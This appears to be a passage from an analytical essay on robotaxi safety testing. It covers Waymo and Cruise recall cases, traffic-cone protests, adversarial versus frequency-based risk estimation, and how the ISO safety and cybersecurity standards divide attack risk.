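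Waymo's cars can request help from remote staff when they cannot resolve a situation. The company says an independent audit found this arrangement in line with good practice. Its crash rates still reflect the software and the staff together, and they may not hold if each employee has to help many more cars. A simulator that leaves out the remote staff tests a different system from the one on the road.

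Another objection is that empty cars have nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. A rough upper limit supports the reply. Suppose half the miles were empty and had no injury crashes, but would have had as many as the other half if the cars had carried passengers. Waymo's count would then double to 366, still 64 per cent below the human figure.

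The crash count misses some harm. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide without touching it, the crash is not in Waymo's comparison. Waymo leaves such crashes out to be consistent with police records, which omit them for human drivers. The count also leaves out blocked streets. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that in a quarter of the robotaxi incidents the city of Austin logged between July 2023 and June 2026, the cars blocked traffic or ignored directions from the police. This is a share of complaints, not a rate per mile, so it cannot show whether the problem is growing. Still, Yoshida and Koopman have a point in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* when they call fewer crashes per mile "table stakes", the least that a robotaxi company should offer.

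Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on formal verification, raised a different objection in October 2026, that no standard specifies what the tests of a driving system must cover. Waymo sets its own acceptance criteria and has outsiders review them. China's national standard GB 44721-2026 makes a set of safety requirements for automated driving compulsory.

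A fixed list of tests can catch many faults. When Liu and colleagues checked Autoware for 14 basic driving skills, it had only 6. But its roundabout fault appeared in the long simulated drives, where nobody had chosen the situation in advance.

### Failures that came to light on the road

Recall reports and official investigations show what kinds of failure got past the companies' own tests.

#### The towed pickup

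In December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, angled across two lanes. A Waymo car drove into the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software, explaining that the software had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go because it was facing one way and moving another.

Random testing in a simulator could have found this failure only if the traffic model included badly towed vehicles, and a model fitted to ordinary driving would hardly ever produce one. The directed searches described earlier would also mostly have missed it, because they change the paths of vehicles moving under their own power. A tester who thought to add a towed vehicle and vary its angle as one of the disturbances would probably have found the failure in a few runs.

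All the cars run the same software, so one odd object can cause every car that meets it to fail. The second collision revealed the same failure as the first, and a statistical calculation that treats the two as independent overstates how much the tester knows.

#### The Cruise pedestrian

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but struck her. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 cars. Teoh and colleagues note that this crash and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018 were each enough to end a company's programme.

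Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If Cruise had driven about 5 million miles by then, as Koopman's figure suggests, there was a 5 to 39 per cent chance that the fault would have shown up in its road record.

A directed search would have faced another obstacle, because adaptive stress testing ends a run at the first collision and the most dangerous mistake here came afterward. The search would have reported an unavoidable crash with a pedestrian, which an engineer might well have set aside. To find the real fault, the tester would have needed a simulator that kept running after the impact and a further requirement, such as "after hitting a person, do not move". With both, the search would have been easy, because the tester could have started every run at the moment of collision.

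#### Gates and chains

In May 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because of low-speed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Its recall report lists 16 such collisions between 2022 and 2024, none with injuries. The failure recurred in ordinary driving because these barriers are common, but each crash was minor enough to look like an isolated event.

A search that sends object positions straight to the planning software, as in the truck and Lincoln tests, could not have found a failure to recognise a thin chain. A search that feeds simulated camera and laser data to the software might have found it, if the simulator reproduced how little of a chain those sensors pick up. Simulators tend to leave out such details.

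#### School buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus shows its red lights and extends its stop sign. In the autumn of 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo cars that drove past stopped buses. By late November the school district in Austin had counted 19 cases that school year, including 5 after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December. The district reported further cases, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own inquiry.

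A search that minimises the distance to a collision would not count these events as failures, because the cars did not hit anyone. The rule is simple to write in temporal logic: at every moment, if a bus ahead has its red lights on, the car does not pass it. A search that used this rule as its score and varied the bus's position, the road layout and the timing of the lights would have had a good chance of finding violations.

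The failed repair shows how hard it is to confirm a fix. If a car wrongly passed one stopped bus in 200, it would take about 600 correct stops in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that an update had made violations any rarer. Replaying the recorded incidents is much faster, but the software may pass those tests and still fail when the bus stands at a slightly different angle. Searching for failures in variations of each recorded incident would be a better check.

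In a comment on his blog, Koopman argues that society will judge robotaxis by individual incidents, regardless of their average safety record. The bus cases suggest why, since a parent in Austin would want such incidents to stop even if injury crashes had fallen by 82 per cent. Smart Cities Dive lists similar behaviour alongside the favourable crash statistics, including cars that drove into flooded streets or got in the way of emergency vehicles.

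### Traffic cones

These failures were all accidental. In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began deliberately stopping driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A car with a cone on it stopped, turned on its hazard lights and stayed where it was until somebody took the cone away. The group posted a video explaining the method shortly before California regulators voted on whether to let the companies expand.

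The cone is a physical adversarial input that nobody optimised. The protesters had no copy of the software, no substitute model and no simulator. They needed only one success that anyone could see and repeat. The same cone worked on cars from both Waymo and Cruise, so it transferred better than most of the printed stop-sign patterns. It probably worked on both because each company had sensibly decided that a car with an unexplained object on its bonnet should not drive.

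The companies' own tests could easily have missed the problem, or treated it as correct behaviour. Simulations of random traffic would not include people putting cones on cars, and a stationary car would score very well in a search for collisions. To find this failure, a tester would have to let simulated pedestrians touch the car and require that the car not block the road for long.

People have used the cars' caution in other ways. In 2024, men in San Francisco kept a Waymo car from moving by standing in front of it, and harassed the woman inside. They needed no equipment and only had to know that the car would not drive at a person. Waymo can't simply remove that behaviour, because the low number of pedestrian injuries depends on it.

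## Whether the way risk is estimated gives attackers an advantage

Counting failures and sampling them on purpose are two ways of estimating the same number, the chance that the system fails in ordinary operation. An attacker chooses the input instead of drawing it from the disturbance model. Suppose a system has several failure modes. Mode i occurs naturally with probability pᵢ per trip, and an attack that aims at it works with probability sᵢ. Then

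natural failures per trip ≈ p₁ + p₂ + …

success rate of a well-informed attacker = the largest of s₁, s₂, …

A mode that adds almost nothing to the sum may still be the one that an attacker would pick.

### Two failure modes and money to repair one

Take two failure modes that do equal harm. The common one occurs naturally once in 10,000 trips and the rare one once in a billion. Attacks trigger the common mode 10 per cent of the time and the rare mode 50 per cent of the time. The developer can afford to repair only one, and attackers then use the other. If there are a attacks per trip, the failures that remain per trip are

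after repairing the common mode: 10⁻⁹ + 0.5a

after repairing the rare mode: 10⁻⁴ + 0.1a

These are equal when 0.4a is about 10⁻⁴, so a is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, or 2.5 attacks per 10,000 trips. Below that rate, repairing the common mode prevents more harm.

| Attacks per million trips | Failures per million trips, common mode repaired | Failures per million trips, rare mode repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 100 |
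| 1 | 0.5 | 100.1 |
| 250 | 125 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 200 |

At the break-even point, people attack the cars two and a half times as often as the common mode occurs by itself. A developer with a failure this common should therefore usually repair it first. But the break-even rate falls as the system improves. If the common mode occurred once in 10 million trips, one attack in about 4 million trips would make the rare mode the better one to repair.

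Either kind of estimate would rank the common failure mode above the rare one. In 50 million trips, a developer who counts failures would expect 5,000 of the common kind and would have a 5 per cent chance of seeing the rare kind at all. A perfect rare-event estimate would give the correct probability for each, and the rare mode would make up one hundred-thousandth of the total failure probability.

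### Does counting failures help attackers?

The argument against frequency-based estimates is that they miss failures that almost never happen naturally. A developer who fixes only the failures seen so far will leave the rare failure mode in every car. For example, random testing of the commercial truck planner found no failures to fix, but directed searches found collisions.

Rare-event methods only partly correct this, because most of them favour likely failures. Both methods that Warner and colleagues used on the truck take the disturbance model as an input, and the failures from their diffusion model were about as likely as ordinary random noise. Likely failures are useful to an engineer estimating ordinary risk, but an attacker has no reason to prefer likely inputs.

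In the two-mode example, a perfect sampler of the failure distribution would return the rare mode once in 100,000 failures, so a thousand samples would have a 1 per cent chance of including it. A search for the most likely failure would return the common mode every time.

The braking car shows the same bias. Its most likely crash comes from a frozen sensor, but a constant error of 6 metres in all seven readings also causes one. If the errors are independent, the probability density of the constant sequence is about 700 million times lower, so a likelihood-weighted search would hardly ever return it. But it may be the easiest crash to cause for an attacker who can shift the sensor's readings by a fixed amount.

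Counting also has an advantage over simulation, because real streets contain people who interfere with cars. The traffic-cone protests became part of the companies' operating records, but a simulator whose disturbance model comes from ordinary driving would never have produced them. A frequency-based estimate includes attacks at the rate they have happened, whereas a rare-event estimate leaves them out unless the tester adds them. But the count for a new attack is zero until somebody tries it.

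### Does sampling failures help attackers?

The opposite worry is that rare-event methods find failures that attackers would otherwise have to find themselves. A frequency-based estimate produces a count and some incident reports, while a rare-event estimate also produces a search program, a list of failures and often a trained network that can generate more of them.

The search programs are a small part of the problem, because researchers have already published the methods. An attacker also doesn't need to estimate risk, because plain falsification is enough. A developer who refuses to use these methods therefore doesn't keep them from attackers.

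The truck tests took little computing, but Warner and colleagues had the company's planner running in a commercial simulator. To run a similar search, an attacker outside the company would have to steal the software, experiment on a real vehicle or use a substitute model. Most of the sign attacks designed on substitute models failed on commercial cars.

A leaked list of failures would save the attacker this work, but only for failures that the attacker could cause or wait for. To use one of the truck failures, an attacker would have to make the truck misplace a nearby vehicle by the right distance at the right moments. The Autoware roundabout error is much easier to exploit, because anyone with a car could edge into the roundabout at the position that leaves the automated car stuck. An attacker could also wait for the low sun that blinded openpilot's camera, though no one can produce it.

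Whether a search helps attackers on balance also depends on how many of its discoveries the developer repairs. Let h be the chance that attackers would find a given failure without help, r the chance that the developer repairs it in time, and l the chance that the record of an unrepaired failure leaks. If these are independent, the chance that attackers end up with a working failure is

without the search: h

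with the search: (1 − r) × [h + (1 − h) l]

With h at 5 per cent and l at 10 per cent, a developer who repairs 80 per cent of the failures lowers the attackers' chance from 5 to 2.9 per cent, while one who repairs only half raises it to 7.3 per cent. The developer must repair about 66 per cent to keep the chance at 5 per cent. The values of h and l are invented, but the example shows how a developer could make attacks easier by collecting failures without repairing enough of them.

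Incident records can leak information in the same way, and many in the United States are public. Parashar and Fan used a language model to turn published crash reports into test scenarios, and an attacker could do the same.

The choice between the two estimates therefore seems to matter less to an attacker than what the developer does with the result. This conclusion rests on argument, because none of the experiments described earlier tested it. A test would need two developers with similar systems, one guided by counted failures and the other by sampled ones, and attackers who try to break both systems after the repairs. Warner and colleagues ran random and directed tests on the same planner, but they did not include an attacker.

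### The dispute over fixed probabilities

Risk analysts have argued about a similar question in counter-terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the new US Department of Homeland Security adopted probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers had developed for accidents in nuclear reactors. It used the formula

risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences

The section on physical attacks uses the same form of calculation for altered stop signs. Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the approach in 2010, arguing that every probability is conditional on what the analyst knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorism and natural or engineered hazards.

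Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker may know the analyst's estimates and react to them. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker reads the ranking, avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they seem too hard, and carries out the third. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker read it. If the attacker instead trusts the experts and carries out the attack they rate most likely to succeed, even a random ranking would correctly predict the choice.

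Their formula-based objection applies directly to vehicles, because an attack's chance of success depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait. Suppose a sign pattern works only in low sun, which occurs 1 per cent of the time. An attacker who acts at random times succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts, while one who waits for low sun succeeds every time. A laboratory average over lighting conditions therefore does not measure the success rate in the formula, which depends partly on when the attacker chooses to act.

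#### An example with two targets

Fixed probabilities can mislead even if the attacker never sees them. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30 per cent chance of working, or plan B, with a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack on an unprotected target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting deaths at either to 200,000.

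Plan B looks better to the attacker, so a simple analysis puts all the protection there. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. With probability 0.6 it will, and the attacker uses it. With probability 0.4 it won't, and the attacker tries A instead. The expected number of lives saved is

protecting B heavily: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

protecting both lightly: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

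Splitting the protection reduces expected deaths from 180,000 to 144,000. If the attacker can't learn anything useful in advance, they always attack B, and heavy protection there saves 540,000 lives, compared with 480,000 if the protection is split. The right defence depends on what the attacker can find out, which the formula doesn't include.

#### Misleading averages

Past attack records can mislead as well. Brown and Cox made up these success rates for two kinds of attacker:

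| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row will protect against attack A. But B works better for both groups. A has the higher average only because the elite attackers mostly chose it. If the new protection pushes those attackers towards B, they will succeed more often. The example is somewhat artificial, since it is unclear why elite attackers would choose the less successful attack a thousand times. The same problem can still affect vehicle tests, because an average over attack methods, cars and skill levels does not show what a skilled attacker would achieve with the best method.

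#### The reply and the counter-reply

Ezell responded that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show the proposed alternatives would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

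Brown and Cox also disputed the evidence that experts and computer models can predict attacks. Ezell had pointed to a US military forecasting programme that aimed for 80 per cent accuracy. They quoted the programme's own evaluation, in which naive models came close to this target by predicting that present conditions would continue. Such a model misses every new conflict. A forecast of attacks on robotaxis based on past incidents would have the same weakness, and would have missed the first attack that used a traffic cone.

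Brown and Cox are right about the general claim, but their examples do not show how often fixed probabilities lead to bad decisions. In their own example, the simple analysis gives the right answer when the attacker can learn little. They also accept that analysts can model an attacker's future information, for instance with a decision tree. The main remaining dispute is whether analysts know enough to estimate the values such a model needs.

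The attack rate in the two-mode example is a number of this kind. Using 2.5 attacks per 10,000 trips as a threshold is safer than forecasting the rate. The developer then only has to judge whether the rate could plausibly exceed the threshold, and can revise that judgement if somebody publishes an easy attack.

### How road-vehicle standards divide the problem

Three international standards divide these risks by cause. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, ISO 21448 covers dangerous behavior that occurs without a fault, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks.

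Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, whether somebody could still prevent it, and *exposure*. The consultancy Kugler Maag explains exposure as how often the operating situation arises, rated from E0 to E4. For headlights failing on a winding road at night, exposure depends on how often people drive on such roads in the dark. Automotive IQ's *Car safety* describes exposure more loosely, as the likelihood of the hazardous event itself. Both descriptions refer to how often something happens in ordinary use. An attacker can wait for a rare situation or create one, so a low exposure rating gives no protection against attack.

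*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) deals with problems such as a camera system that cannot interpret a scene correctly. One chapter covers the remaining risk from unknown scenarios, which are dangerous situations that nobody has identified yet. The search methods described earlier are well suited to finding these situations. The standard also covers misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee, including misuse by other road users.

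ISO's standard on the safety of the intended functionality excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. The draft version, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gives the example of a driver who uses a fake hand to fool a sensor on the steering wheel. ISO's related framework for motorway testing, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), also excludes misuse and cybersecurity. A developer could follow both documents carefully and never search for failures from an attacker's point of view.

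#### Attack feasibility

That task belongs to ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), the full title of ISO/SAE 21434. It defines risk in terms of an attack's impact and its *feasibility*, which means how easy the attack is to carry out. Natural frequency plays no part in the definition. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, point out that the standard leaves the choice of rating method open. One option is to add up points for the effort an attack requires. They describe the scale used in EVITA, a research project on vehicle security:

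| What the attacker needs | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) | 19 (more than six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (none) | 8 (several kinds of expert) |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 (public) | 11 (known to only a few people) |
| Access to the target | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (over a month and over 100 targets) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several custom-made tools) |

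A total of 0 to 9 points gives the highest feasibility rating, and 25 or more gives the lowest. If an attacker can reach a goal in several ways, the easiest way determines the rating, but if the attacker has to complete several steps, the hardest step determines it. The rule for several ways is consistent with an attacker picking the best failure mode, whereas a failure probability adds up the probabilities of all the modes.

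On this scale a traffic cone scores at most about 1 point, so it is among the most feasible attacks possible. A different method that the standard allows gives nearly the opposite answer. It multiplies four numbers,

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction,

and the attack vector ranges from 0.2 to 0.85, with higher values for attacks from farther away. A cone has to touch the car, so even with the most favourable values for everything else it scores 0.9, while the same attack from a distance could score 3.9. The formula comes from a scoring system for software vulnerabilities, and it suits a person standing in the street rather badly.

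It is also unclear which standard covers an attack that uses a cone or a printed sign. Such an attack deliberately exploits a weakness in perception or planning. ISO 21448 covers those weaknesses, while ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks. The definitions in ISO/SAE 21434 seem broad enough to include this kind of attack, since a vulnerability can be any weakness that an attacker could exploit. But in a company with separate safety and security teams, each team could reasonably expect the other to handle it.

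### Remedies

#### A separate attacker model

The simplest remedy is to keep the failure probability as it is and also report the estimated success rate of the best attack that testers can find, along with the effort that attack takes. The developer can then combine the two estimates for a range of attack rates, as in the two-mode table.

Developers can also add attacks to the disturbance model, for example by assuming that a fixed share of trips contains a particular attack. Importance sampling can handle this, but the modeled attacks stay the same after the developer makes a repair. If they all target the rare mode, repairing that mode appears to stop every attack. The break-even rate then comes out at 2 attacks per 10,000 trips instead of 2.5, because the model leaves out attackers who switch to the common mode. The error is small here, but it would be larger if the second-best attack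 worked nearly as well as the best one.

*Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* proposes a joint assessment to keep safety and security teams from working separately. Its method uses a single tree to show how a fault or an attack can lead to the same loss, then rates both with one risk matrix. The method was tried on the automatic emergency braking of an experimental vehicle. A shared tree should make it harder for both teams to miss a case like the traffic cone. But the matrix still has to put how often a failure occurs naturally and how much effort an attack takes on one scale, and there is no natural way to convert one into the other.

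#### Hedging and resilience

When attack probabilities are uncertain, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option whose worst outcome over the plausible range is least bad. If the developer believes that attacks could be anywhere from zero to 100 per million trips, the worst outcomes are 50 failures per million after repairing the common mode and 110 after repairing the rare one, so under this rule the developer repairs the common mode first. If the range extends to 1,000 attacks per million, the worst outcomes are 500 and 200, so the developer repairs the rare mode first. The rule is cautious, and if no attacks come, the developer who repaired the rare mode has left 100 natural failures per million trips in place.

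They also favour resilience, which means limiting the damage whatever the cause. For a car, this could mean driving more slowly when sensors disagree. Suppose a measure that halves the harm from both modes cost the same as repairing one. It would be better than repairing either mode if there were between 200 and 333 attacks per million trips. It would not be the best choice far outside that range, but the developer would not need to know which mode attackers will use.

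#### Worst-case search within feasible inputs

To find the failures an attacker would use, testers can remove the likelihood from the search. Let A be the set of disturbances that a person could physically produce, and c(x) the effort that disturbance x takes. The search is then

minimise c(x) subject to ρ(x) ≤ 0 and x in A.

Searching for the failure that takes an attacker the least effort has the same form as searching for the most likely failure. In adaptive stress testing, the developer replaces the log-probability in the reward with a penalty for effort. The algorithms and simulators can stay the same, so a developer who already uses rare-event methods can run this search with little extra work. A developer who only counts failures has to build the tools first.

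The difficult part is choosing A and c. If A is too small, the search makes the system look safer than it is, as the first stop-sign attacks did before their designers accounted for braking and tracking. If A is too large, it will nearly always contain a failure. For Gaussian noise, the isoperimetric bound implies that most noisy images are close to an error even when the error rate is tiny. The developer then needs the effort scores to decide which failures to repair. These scores are rough judgements, but the effort they estimate matters to an attacker.

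#### Controlled disclosure

A developer can publish a failure probability without telling attackers much, because they cannot work out from the number where the failures are. A proposal distribution reveals far more, because it is designed to generate failures. Yet an outsider needs it to check a rare-event estimate, because the whole estimate depends on it. The developer could show the proposal distribution and the unrepaired failures to a regulator or an independent assessor in confidence, and publish the failures once the cars on the road have the repair.

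The EVITA scale gives a rough idea of how much harder secrecy makes an attack. Suppose that an attack requires up to six months of work (10 points), an expert (6), knowledge that only a few employees have (11) and brief access to a car (1). The total of 28 puts it in the least feasible class. If the secret knowledge becomes public, the total falls to 17, which is in the middle class. If someone publishes complete instructions that anybody can follow in a day, the total falls to 1.

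Brown and Cox suggest that openness can sometimes deter attackers. In their example with two targets, an attacker who can research both attack plans will not attack if neither would work, so the chance of an attack drops from 100 to 72 per cent. They count this as the lowest risk to the defender, but all of the attacks that still happen succeed. With the best defence in each case, their figures imply 144,000 expected deaths when the attacker can research both plans and 60,000 when the attacker can research neither. Their suggestion is more convincing for information about defences, since evidence that a company finds and repairs its weaknesses quickly may persuade an attacker not to look for them.

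Secrecy does not prevent an attack as simple as placing a traffic cone on a car, and it keeps useful warnings from other companies. The cone worked on both Waymo and Cruise cars, so a company that found the weakness privately would have had good reason to tell its competitors. The researchers who hid stop signs from a commercial car told the manufacturers but did not publish the name of the vulnerable model. The manufacturer could then fix the weakness before attackers learned which car to target, but owners could not know they were affected.
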